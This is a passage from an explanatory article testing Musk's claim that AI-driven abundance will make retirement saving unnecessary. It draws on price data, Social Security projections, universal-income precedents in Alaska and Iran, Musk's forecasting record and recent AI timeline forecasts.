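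Musk could also answer that the cost disease affects only work machines can't yet do, and that humanoid robots will do all of it. Schrager replies that growing old with robot companions "sounds pretty grim", and that older people need company to keep their minds sharp. She is probably right that they need company. But much of a carer's work is lifting, washing, cooking and keeping track of pills, and many people would happily accept a machine for those jobs if it let them afford a few hours of human company.

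### Has technology made other things dearer before?

Ray claims that every wave of new technology lowered some prices and raised others, and American price records fit that pattern. Overall, consumer prices rose 87 per cent between 2000 and 2025. Clothing costs about the same as it did in 2000, and the official index for televisions had fallen by about 97 per cent by 2022, partly because statisticians count a better screen as a price cut. But rents more than doubled, and the index for hospital services more than tripled.

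In 1901 American families spent about 43 per cent of their budgets on food, 14 per cent on clothing and 23 per cent on housing. By 2024 food had fallen to 12.9 per cent and clothing to 2.5 per cent, while housing had risen to 33.4 per cent, according to Meyers, Paulin and Thiel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Farm machinery and textile mills had made food and clothing cheaper. Families spent the savings on bigger homes, cars and medicine, so the amount of money they needed did not fall by half.

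None of this proves that technology caused the increases. Restrictions on building helped to drive up rents, and the way America pays for medicine has a lot to do with hospital prices. Vehicle insurance is a clearer case of technology raising costs. Spending on it rose by 12.3 per cent in 2024, and the likely reasons Meyers and colleagues give include worse accidents, a shortage of mechanics, and advanced parts and infotainment systems that make cars more expensive to repair. When Diamandis mentioned people who fear that AI data centres will push up consumer prices, Musk conceded, "They're not entirely wrong."

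So "every wave" is too strong, but Ray is right that cheap goods and expensive services have long coexisted. This continued in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average household spent 8.0 per cent more on shelter and 6.3 per cent more on health insurance than in 2024, while consumer prices rose by 2.6 per cent.

### Robot surgeons and longer lives

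Musk answers the healthcare objection by predicting that medicine will be among the first things to become abundant. On the podcast, he said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be a better surgeon than the best humans in three years, or four with a margin for error. By then, he said, there would probably be more robot surgeons than human ones. He also said that everyone would have "medical care that is better than what the president receives right now" and that going to medical school was already "pointless".

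Musk argued that robots' software, chips and dexterity are all improving exponentially, and that these gains multiply one another. Diamandis added that robot surgeons would all share what they learned, and that too much coffee or a quarrel at home would not affect their work. Musk compared them with the machines that already reshape the eye in laser surgery, which nobody would want done with a hand-held laser. But that operation is short and highly standardised, and removing a tumour from a bleeding patient with unusual anatomy is much harder to automate. The pace of improvement affects when robot surgery might arrive, but even Blundin assumed it would not start in the United States.

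Even if Musk is right about the surgeons, the effect on a retired person's bills would be indirect, because older Americans rarely pay a surgeon themselves. Insurance premiums made up about two-thirds of the average household's healthcare spending in 2024, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures covering all ages. The law sets the standard Medicare premium at roughly a quarter of what the programme spends per older member on doctors' visits and outpatient care, so the premium would fall only after those costs did. Medicare also doesn't pay for long-term help with washing, dressing and eating, the expense most likely to use up someone's savings.

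Better medicine would also give people more years to pay for. Schrager's example is a cure for cancer, which would be wonderful but would make retirements longer. Musk expects longer lives too. When Diamandis told him of a prediction that human lifespans could double within ten years, he wasn't sure about doubling but expected a "significant increase". Fortune (2026) quotes his view that people are "pre-programmed to die" and that the program can be changed. Healthy 75-year-olds could normally pay for a longer life by working longer, but in Musk's future there may be no jobs for them.

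The effect of a longer retirement depends on how far other costs fall. If a year of retirement becomes 20 per cent cheaper but retirement lasts 30 years instead of 20, the total cost rises by 20 per cent. If each year becomes 65 per cent cheaper, the total falls by about half, even with the extra ten years. Schrager's point is therefore strongest if AI's effects are moderate, as she expects, and weak if they are as large as Musk describes.

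### What a retired household would still have to pay

Households headed by someone aged 65 or over spent an average of $61,432 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025). Housing was the largest expense, at more than a third of the total according to Money Talks News' *Retirees Spend $61,432 a Year on Average. Here’s Where the Money Goes* (2026). Food cost $7,940. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over spent $7,918 on healthcare, which can serve as an estimate for the whole 65-and-over group.

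The next scenario cuts the price of everything robots could plausibly produce by 90 per cent and leaves the prices of land and personal care unchanged. The survey doesn't divide spending this way, so the split is an estimate. If housing costs $22,000 and older households divide that spending as other households do, about $10,100 goes on rent, mortgage interest and property tax, and about $500 on personal services such as help at home. Healthcare prices might or might not fall, so the table includes one column in which Musk is right about medicine and one in which medical bills don't fall at all.

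| Yearly spending | In 2024 | Robots also make medicine cheap | Medical bills stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, mortgage interest, property tax | $10,100 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| Personal services | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Healthcare | $7,900 | $790 | $7,900 |
| Food | $7,900 | $790 | $790 |
| Everything else | $35,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Total | $61,400 | about $15,700 | about $22,800 |

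The household still needs between a quarter and three-eighths of what it spends today. That is a huge drop, though not to "next to nothing", and it supports Musk's case more than his critics acknowledge. The average Social Security pension for one retired worker is $2,095 a month, or about $25,100 a year. That would cover the household's bills in either column without any savings, and many couples have two pensions, so anyone certain of this future has a real argument for saving less.

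The result is sensitive to rent, however. If land costs rose by 80 per cent, as they did in the two-product economy, the totals would be about $23,800 and $30,900, and one pension would cover only the lower figure. It would cover neither if Congress also let the trust fund run out and benefits fell by a quarter. Tenants are in a weaker position because the $10,100 is an average that includes many owners who have paid off their mortgages. Someone who rents a flat for $1,400 a month pays $16,800 a year, even if furniture becomes cheap.

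Older people have less to gain when cars and clothes become cheap, because they drive less and buy fewer things. *Average Spending by Age for Those 55 and Over* (Fuscaldo, 2025) reports that household spending drops by nearly $17,000 as people grow older, while one major cost jumps.

The average also understates costs for the people who need the most help. The $500 for personal services combines a large majority who pay nothing with a few who pay a great deal, and the survey excludes nursing-home residents. At $34 an hour, roughly what American agencies charged in 2024, 30 hours of care a week costs about $53,000 a year. A widow who needs that much care would have to find more than $68,000 a year if robots can't provide it or she doesn't want them to, even if everything else, including food and medicine, were cheap. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pays for long-term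 care only after recipients have used up nearly all their savings, and it often gives them little choice about who provides it.

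## Whether everyone will share in the wealth

If robots cut most prices by 90 per cent, the average older household would still have bills of roughly $16,000 to $23,000 a year. Musk's argument only works if everyone can pay such bills or no longer has to. He switches between three ways this could happen. Goods could become so cheap that anyone can buy them, the government could send everyone money, or people could simply have whatever they want.

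These would affect a retired woman without savings differently. Cheap goods would help her only if she had some money to spend. She could live on a government cheque only if it was big enough. A right to whatever she wants would make money unnecessary, but nobody can grant that right for things that are scarce. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that X users asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, and that he stood by his idea. Somebody would still have to decide who got a penthouse, or Royle's larger home in the better location, whether by price, lottery or waiting list.

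### What Musk said when pressed

Musk used all three ideas within about twenty minutes on *Moonshots*, moving from people having whatever they want to falling prices and then to government cheques. He also agreed with Diamandis that "universal high stuff" and services might be a better name than universal high income. In The Singju Post's transcript, he starts to ask how big the cheques should be and who should get them, but doesn't finish the question.

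Musk cited the pandemic cheques and a recent payment of $1,776 to members of the armed forces. The three rounds of cheques gave a single adult at most $3,200 over about a year, roughly what the average Social Security pension pays in six weeks. Musk concluded, "Nobody's going to starve is what I'm saying," but avoiding starvation takes much less than a high income.

Blundin asked who would get access to the first robot surgeons if Tesla had built only 10,000 of them. Musk replied that people don't understand how many robots there will be, but didn't say how access would be shared. Later, when Diamandis wanted ideas for the next XPrize, Musk suggested a prize for designing universal high income, then wondered how anyone would know whether a design worked.

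By April 2026 Musk had settled on cheques from the federal government, which Basic Income Earth Network (2026) describes as a long-term plan. Reports differ on who would get them. According to The Washington Times (2026), Musk wanted payments for Americans who lose their jobs to AI, while eWeek wrote of cheques for every citizen. Musk's post supports both readings, because it calls the income "universal" and also the best way to deal with unemployment. The difference matters to a retired 70-year-old, who might get nothing from a scheme for displaced workers.

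### High income and basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, usually enough only for basic needs. Musk has long said he expects something better. Fortune (2023) reported that in 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, "We won't have universal basic income," and predicted a universal high income instead. He has never said how much that income would be.

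Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, said on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis in 2026 that he couldn't see how to reach a high income without "major political realignment". He thought a basic income would probably have to come first. The next table gives the cost of paying all 340 million Americans Yang's amount, the average Social Security pension, or an income close to what an older household spends now.

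| Yearly payment per person | Total cost | Share of today's $30 trillion economy | Share of an economy ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | 14% | 1.4% |
| $25,100 | $8.5 trillion | 28% | 2.8% |
| $60,000 | $20.4 trillion | 68% | 6.8% |

Bergman told GOBankingRates that free money for people of all ages and incomes was "crazy", because "we don't have the money to pay for it". He is right that the country couldn't afford a universal high income today, since it would take two-thirds of output. But in an economy ten times as large, the same payment would take only slightly more than the 5.3 per cent of output that Social Security takes now. If Musk is right about robots, the country could afford it.

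Even if the economy produced enough to give everyone a high income, the government would still need a way to pay for it. Somebody would own that output, so the government would have to tax the owners, buy them out or create new money. Creating money risks inflation if output grows too slowly. Musk agreed with Diamandis that his plan was not about taxation and redistribution, which rules out taxing the owners, the most obvious option.

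### Who owns the machines

Most of the advisers' objections to this part of Musk's case are that an economy can produce a lot without everyone getting a share. Vahdat told GOBankingRates that Musk's argument was like saying you needn't save because US GDP is $30 trillion and there are many billionaires. GDP already comes to about $88,000 per American, yet about one in ten people over 65 lives below the official poverty line, which is around $15,000 a year for an older person living alone. Fortune (2026) put Musk's own wealth at more than $1.1 trillion in June. Divided equally among Americans, that would be a single payment of about $3,200 each, the same as the pandemic cheques combined.

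Sharing $88,000 a head is expensive for people who have more than that, but Musk expects goods to be so plentiful that giving them away would cost almost nothing. People already share some things this way, such as encyclopedias and basic AI chatbots. If a robot could produce a decent meal for five cents, charities alone could feed everyone. Housing everyone would be harder, because landowners could still charge for their land.

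Ray told GOBankingRates that even when services are cheap, access depends on the law and on who controls the technology. Riggins, in the milder of his articles for Barchart, wrote that AI creates value but "that value won't automatically flow to everyone". He thought a universal income could work if there were a surplus, a policy and the political will. AI might provide the surplus, but the policy and the will would have to come from voters and politicians.

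Even in Musk's dream world, Jenkin wrote for Fox News, "someone still controls the machines" and someone collects the profits. Americans own very unequal amounts of the assets that produce those profits. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) cites official survey figures for 2024 on income from interest, dividends, rent and similar sources. The highest-income fifth of households received about $10,200 each, and the middle fifth about $1,300. These figures leave out growth inside 401(k)s, so they understate what middle-income savers own. If AI made all such income five times as large, the top group would gain about $41,000 a year and the middle group about $5,000. A household that had stopped saving on Musk's advice would be at the low end of these gains.

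### Do new technologies concentrate wealth?

Jenkin also claimed that technological revolutions "usually concentrate wealth first and fix inequality later if they ever do at all". The British Industrial Revolution fits this pattern. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Historians still argue about the wage figures, but if Allen is right, someone who started work in 1780 could have died before wages began to catch up.

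Inequality can fall while new technology transforms an economy, as it did in the United States in the middle of the twentieth century with electric motors, cars, antibiotics and jet aircraft. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the highest-income 1 per cent of Americans received nearly 24 per cent of pre-tax income in 1928, but only about 9 per cent by the mid-1970s. That share rose again in the computer age, though Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who treat taxes, benefits and unreported income differently, find a much smaller rise.

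So new technology doesn't always concentrate wealth, and Jenkin was safer saying "usually" than "always." The mid-century decades also had a depression, a world war, very high top tax rates, strong unions and a large expansion of schooling, and economists disagree about how much each contributed.

That history supports Musk less than it seems to. Workers shared in the growth of the 1950s mainly because employers needed them and had to pay them more, and Musk expects employers to stop needing them. Retired people, who had no wages to raise, gained through politics instead. The poverty rate among Americans over 65 fell from about 35 per cent in 1959 to around 10 per cent now, largely because Congress raised Social Security pensions steeply around 1970 and then linked them to prices. If AI does most of the work, everyone will depend on politics as retired people do now.

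### Alaska's dividend

Riggins offers Alaska and Iran as evidence that governments can pay everyone. Alaska's scheme began with oil. In 1976 voters changed the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which invests the money around the world. The first deposit was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

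Each year the state may withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* gives this amount as $4.0 billion for the budget year that began in July 2026. Part of the money goes to residents as the Permanent Fund Dividend, or PFD, and the rest pays for schools, police and other services.

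Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive the 2026 dividend of $1,000, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The dividends therefore used only about 15 per cent of the withdrawal. Legislators added $200 for energy relief because war between the United States and Iran had pushed up oil prices and the state's revenue, KSTK (2026) reported. The $1,200 total would replace about two and a half weeks of the average Social Security pension. In *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026), Laurel Renkert, a financial adviser in Anchorage, told recipients to save a third of the money.

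Alaskans' dividends used to be more predictable because the state followed a formula written into law from 1983 to 2015 (Persily, *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, 2026). In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the dividend money to protect the state's savings, which cut the dividend to $1,022. The following year the Alaska Supreme Court made the dividend subject to a yearly vote of the legislature. The formula is still law, but legislators don't have to follow it (Anchorage Daily News, *Myths, misconceptions and the history of the Alaska PFD formula*, 2019). In a recent year when they chose $1,000, it would have paid about $3,900. According to Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*, dividends have tended to be higher in election years.

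Persily calculates that a resident who had received every dividend since 1982 would have collected about $54,000, or an average of $1,200 a year. The dividend has never been close to a retirement income. Even if the state spent the whole $4.0 billion on dividends and found other money for its schools, each recipient would get about $6,700.

Under the same 5 per cent rule, a fund meant to replace a pension would need about $500,000 for each person it paid $25,100 a year. Paying every American that amount would take around $170 trillion, nearly as much as all American households own today. Paying only the 60 million or so people over 65 would take about $30 trillion. An AI boom could make such sums attainable, but the government would have to acquire the assets first. This was easier for Alaska because the state already owned the land where its biggest oil field lies, whereas the United States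 doesn't own the AI companies.

### Iran's cash transfers

For decades, Iran's government kept the prices of petrol, gas, electricity and bread far below market levels. In December 2010 it raised them sharply to fund monthly payments of 455,000 rials, then worth about $45, to nearly every citizen. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income, and poverty fell at first. But the higher prices brought in less than the payments cost, and the government had to cover the difference with other money.

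The government then left the payment unchanged while consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold over ten years, so it lost more than four-fifths of its buying power. Later governments added new payments when they removed other subsidies. In January 2026, during mass protests, Iran announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials for basic goods, worth about $7, or a tenth of the minimum wage.

Riggins is right that even a state much poorer than the United States can pay almost everyone. But an Iranian who had planned a retirement around the 2010 payment would have been destitute by 2020. The law raises Social Security pensions each year in line with prices, a protection that neither of Riggins's precedents offers.

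### Can Social Security go bankrupt?

Social Security is the nearest thing Americans have to a guaranteed income in old age. Bergman's warning early in 2026 that it could go bankrupt within five years was too gloomy. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees, who include the Treasury secretary, publish projections every year. Their *A Message to the Public* (2026) gives a best estimate that the trust fund for retired people and survivors will run out in the last quarter of 2032, nearly two years after Bergman's five years are up.

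When Social Security's retirement fund is empty, pensions would shrink but not stop, because workers and employers will still pay their taxes. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) shows that the programme, including its disability branch, took in $1,449 billion in 2025 and spent $1,609 billion. Income covered 90 per cent of the cost, and the trust funds supplied the other $160 billion. Once the retirement fund is empty, taxes will cover 78 per cent of the pensions due, and the average pension of $2,095 a month would drop to about $1,634.

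News reports sometimes give a later date and a smaller cut because they combine the retirement fund with the better-funded disability fund. The combined reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034, after which incoming revenue would cover 83 per cent of benefits. But Congress would have to change the law before money from one fund could pay for the other's benefits.

Longer-term projections matter more to a 30-year-old. If Congress never acts, the share of retirement benefits that Social Security can pay will fall to 62 per cent by 2100, according to NCPSSM's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). The funding gap over 75 years is about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Congress has strong reasons to act, since more than 70 million people receive benefits and most of them can vote.

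These projections assume fairly ordinary economic growth, and an AI boom would change them in a way that neither Musk nor Bergman discusses. Social Security is funded mainly by a tax on wages, and the trustees' figures imply that the wages it taxes amount to only about a third of GDP. If AI raised output by half and all the extra went to profits, the payroll tax would bring in no more than before. New pensions wouldn't rise either, because the benefit formula is tied to average wages. The country could easily afford to fill the gap, but the money would reach pensioners only if Congress taxed something other than wages.

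### Wages and proposals in 2026

Workers' share of income was already falling before AI could have had much effect. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, workers in non-farm businesses received an average of about 64 per cent of income in pay and benefits between 1947 and 2000. In the third quarter of 2025 they received 53.8 per cent, the lowest figure since the series began. Most of the fall came before 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, and economists blame foreign competition, older kinds of automation, powerful companies and changes in how statisticians measure income. The figures show that output can grow for decades while wages lag behind it, though they don't show that AI is taking workers' share.

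Vahdat saw "zero headway" from the leading AI companies on sharing their wealth or presenting plans to the government, which was too harsh about the plans. In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land, with an equal payout to every adult. He thought the payout might reach $13,500 a year within a decade, a little over half the average pension. In October 2025 Anthropic listed taxes on AI use and a national investment fund among ideas for study. In April 2026, after Vahdat spoke, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, but it didn't settle who would pay for the fund.

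Vahdat's argument about money is stronger. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a charitable foundation with about 26 per cent of the company. That is a real transfer of ownership, but the foundation makes grants. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that AI companies would pay into, which would mainly support training and infrastructure. Neither yet gives anyone an income to retire on.

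The closest the federal government has come to giving everyone a share of the wealth is the Trump accounts that prompted Musk's reply to Ray Dalio. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account, invested in a fund of American shares, for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, that would grow to about $26,000 in today's money by age 67, or about what the average pension pays in a year. The government puts nothing into these accounts for people born before 2025, including everyone now old enough to save for retirement.

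## Whether it will happen within 10 to 20 years

Even if robots make most goods cheap and governments share out the wealth, people who stopped saving could still run short of money if either change comes late. Nobody can check Musk's range of 2036 to 2046 yet, but he gave several nearer dates in the *Moonshots* interview, and some have now passed.

### The forecasts in the interview

Musk apparently recorded the interview on 22 December 2025, because Blundin ended it by promising to return "one year from today, December 22". Musk liked the idea of checking each year what they had said. The table is such a check, made a few weeks early using the dates in The Singju Post's transcript. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary.

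| What Musk expected | By when | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt of computing power at his Colossus 2 data centre, then 1.5 gigawatts | Mid-January, then April 2026 | Roughly right, perhaps a little late |
| Release of Grok 5, his company's next major AI model | March 2026 | Missed |
| Cybercabs, Tesla's driverless taxis, on the road | End of 2026 | Met in September |
| AGI | End of 2026 | Probably a miss by his own test |
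| So many humanoid robots that they "won't be rare" | End of 2027 | Unlikely |
| Robot surgeons better than the best humans | End of 2028, or 2029 with a margin | Not due, and far off |
| No scarcity of goods or services | About 2030 | Not due |
| AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | Not due |

In September an X user asked Musk how close the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was to AGI. He replied that AGI would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). In November, IBTimes UK reported that he was still talking about Grok 5 as a future model. The best AI systems now do some things better than any person and other things worse than most people, so whether one counts as AGI depends on the definition. Anyone who thinks a rival's system already counts would judge Musk's forecast more favorably.

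Musk's forecast for computing power was more accurate. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) puts all of SpaceX's AI computing at about 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, slightly less than he had expected from Colossus 2 alone by April.

### Musk's record on earlier dates

Musk's predictions have often come true, but later than he said. In 2014 Tesla planned to make 500,000 cars a year by 2020. In 2016 Musk moved the target up to 2018, but Tesla made only about 250,000 cars that year and reached about 510,000 in 2020. Established aerospace companies doubted that SpaceX could land its rocket boosters and fly them again, but it has now done so more than 500 times. Musk told Diamandis that mathematics would become "extremely trivial" for AI. That was an exaggeration, but The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture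 Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

His worst record is on driverless cars. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla put Cybercabs into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and that its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of that month. That total grew roughly eightfold in a quarter. Owners of ordinary Teslas are still waiting for cars that need no supervision, which the company promised them for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

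Musk's dates for AI have slipped too. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, Musk posted that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls this the old forecast with a new date, though being superhuman at all digital work is arguably a higher bar. But Marcus is right that Musk's errors tend to make his companies' prospects look better, which is a reason to expect more of them.

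Someone planning for retirement needs to know when abundance will arrive, not just whether it will. If it takes 50% longer than the 10 to 20 years Musk expects, it will arrive between 2041 and 2056, when a person who is 55 today would be between 70 and 85.

### Three things that have to arrive on time

Jenkin argued on Fox News that Musk's idea needs technology to advance on schedule, wealth to spread widely and government to adapt smoothly. He gave no odds. If each has a 70 per cent chance of happening before a particular saver retires, and none affects the odds of the others, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

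The three probably aren't independent. If robots produced enormous wealth, universal payments would be easier to afford, and mass unemployment would give politicians a strong reason to send them. If the technology's arrival raised the chance of each of the other two to 90 per cent, the chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57 per cent.

Speed could also make wide sharing and an adequate government response harder. Musk told Diamandis that AI was moving ten times faster than government, "maybe more", and that government couldn't react to it. If a sudden AI boom had a 70 per cent chance of happening, but left a 50 per cent chance of wide sharing and a 60 per cent chance that government would then cope, the total would fall to 21 per cent. Even if each part had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if their failures never coincided,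 to 70 per cent, if they always did.

Two of Jenkin's conditions also overlap, because government is the most likely means of sharing the wealth. A saver who treats them as a single condition with a 70 per cent chance would estimate a 49 per cent chance for the whole plan. Jenkin's requirement that everything happen "perfectly" is too strict, since a retired person could live well on a clumsy scheme that paid enough.

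His point about schedules still holds after these corrections, because the plan takes as long as its slowest part. Governments can send emergency money quickly. Congress approved the first pandemic cheques in late March 2020, and people began receiving them by mid-April. Permanent schemes have taken years to start paying. Congress created Social Security in 1935, and the first monthly pensions went out in 1940. Alaskans voted for their fund in 1976 and received their first dividend in 1982. At that pace, Congress would have to pass a universal high income by about 2040 for people to receive it by the end of Musk's range.

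### AI has sped up since the advisers wrote

In early 2026 even people who expected dramatic progress in AI thought it was behind schedule. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. On 12 February, about when GOBankingRates was quoting its advisers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

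The group then brought its forecast dates much closer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

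Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 per cent. The evidence is still shaky. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. But their simpler methods, some of which don't rely on METR's figure, also gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

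The evidence on AI's abilities has clearly shifted in Musk's favour. Forecasters who don't run an AI company give his August forecast for digital work roughly even odds. Advisers who dismissed that part of his argument as science fiction in January should take it more seriously now.

That doesn't make a comfortable retirement equally likely. The same forecasters want companies to pause or slow down because they think nobody is on track to make such systems safe. A long pause would delay abundance, and a disaster would prevent it.

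### Robots are coming more slowly

Software can't wash a frail person or mend a roof, so a retired household's costs depend heavily on robots. Tesla announced on 21 October that it had begun making Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, and that the first robots had met its standard for mass production. Musk lowered expectations the same day, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), saying that other companies would get the robots around the end of 2027 and that nobody should expect large-scale sales that year. Tesla designed its first production line to make a million robots a year, but it did not say how many it had made.

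*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the unsolved problems. Surgery depends heavily on good hands, so Musk's forecast of superb robot surgeons by the end of 2028 looks very unlikely. His production dates are also slipping. In March he said on *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* that Tesla would probably reach high volume around the summer of 2027. By December he expected a useful robot at scale in the last quarter of 2027 and did not say how many, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026).

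Other robots have made progress. Google DeepMind reported in November that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96 per cent success, in what it called a proof of concept. That rate is impressive for car parts, but a robot that failed at one lift in 25 could not safely help an 85-year-old out of bed. Errors also add up over a long task, so a robot that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time.

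Musk's dates also require an enormous number of robots. Suppose the world makes a million humanoids in 2028 and doubles its output every year. It would have made one for every American during 2036 and roughly one for every person alive today by the end of 2040. His range isn't absurd on paper, but factories would have to make about 128 million robots in 2035, more than the number of cars, vans and lorries the world now makes in a year. Tesla's car sales grew by about 55 per cent a year between 2013 and 2023, from some 22,000 to 1.8 million, and then stopped growing.

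### The economy has not followed

Faster AI progress helps retirees only if it lowers their bills or raises their income. National figures show little sign of either so far.

- **Growth is about the same.** The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. The estimate available to the advisers in January, for the third quarter of 2025, was also a little over 4 per cent. Some of the recent growth comes from building data centres, which adds to output before AI has made anything cheaper.
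- **Productivity has not picked up.** Output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of its range over the past two years.
- **Prices are rising faster.** The government sets each year's Social Security increase by comparing consumer prices in the third quarter with those a year before. That comparison gave 2.8 per cent in 2025 and 3.6 per cent in 2026. The war with Iran pushed up oil prices, so AI is not the main suspect, but Musk had predicted falling prices.

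In March Musk told Diamandis that tenfold economic growth in ten years was "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring something like a third world war. At 4.3 per cent a year, tenfold growth takes about 55 years. Musk expects growth to accelerate, but the longer that takes, the faster the economy would have to grow afterwards. If it grows by 4 per cent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow by about 52 per cent a year for the next five to reach ten times its present size.

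Slow productivity growth in 2026 does not prove Musk wrong, because new technology often takes a long time to raise productivity. American cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged whole buildings around electric motors. Musk similarly said on the podcast that people still do office work that AI could do because there was "a lot of inertia", and that companies would change only when rivals using more AI began to beat them. AI may well spread faster than electric motors did, but if it took as long, counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the large gains would arrive in the 2060s.

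### If the jobs go first

Riggins argued on Barchart that AI could put millions of people out of work long before any universal income reached them, and that this would make retirement planning more important than it is now. Musk himself expects a bumpy transition in which white-collar jobs go first, because automating them doesn't require robots. That order is bad for savers, because an office worker could lose her salary to software years before robots make her rent or her mother's care cheaper.

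Some white-collar workers already face a weaker job market. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists AI only as a possible cause, and higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the fall. It attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. Most people in their fifties still have their jobs, but those who lose one may struggle to find another.

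In a hypothetical case, a single woman loses her office job at the start of 2028, when she is 55, and never finds another. Abundance arrives at the start of 2040, well within Musk's range. She spends $40,000 a year in today's money, gets $500 a week in unemployment benefits for the 26 weeks that most states allow, and claims a reduced Social Security pension of $1,400 a month at 62.

| Years | Her age | Income in the period | Spending | Needed from savings |
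|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 55 | $13,000 | $40,000 | $27,000 |
| 2029 to 2034 | 56 to 61 | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 2035 to 2039 | 62 to 66 | $84,000 | $200,000 | $116,000 |
| Total | | $97,000 | $480,000 | $383,000 |

So even if Musk is right, she will need about $383,000 before tax and investment returns. The typical American household aged 55 to 64 with retirement accounts had $185,000 in them in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. With that and her unemployment benefit, she could support herself for about five years, or nearly six if her savings earned a real return of 5 per cent. She would run out of money before she could claim any pension. She could get by for longer if she found part-time work or sold a house, but she would also have to arrange health insurance until Medicare starts at 65.

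She could at least use her 401(k), because people who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can usually withdraw from that employer's plan without the 10 per cent penalty. They lose this right if they move the money into an IRA. A 40-year-old in the same position would normally pay the penalty.

Congress might well help if millions of people lost their jobs at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, it extended unemployment benefits to as many as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. At $500 a week, 99 weeks of benefits would pay her about $49,500 instead of $13,000, and she would still need roughly $346,000 of her own money to last until 2040.

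## What a saver loses by stopping

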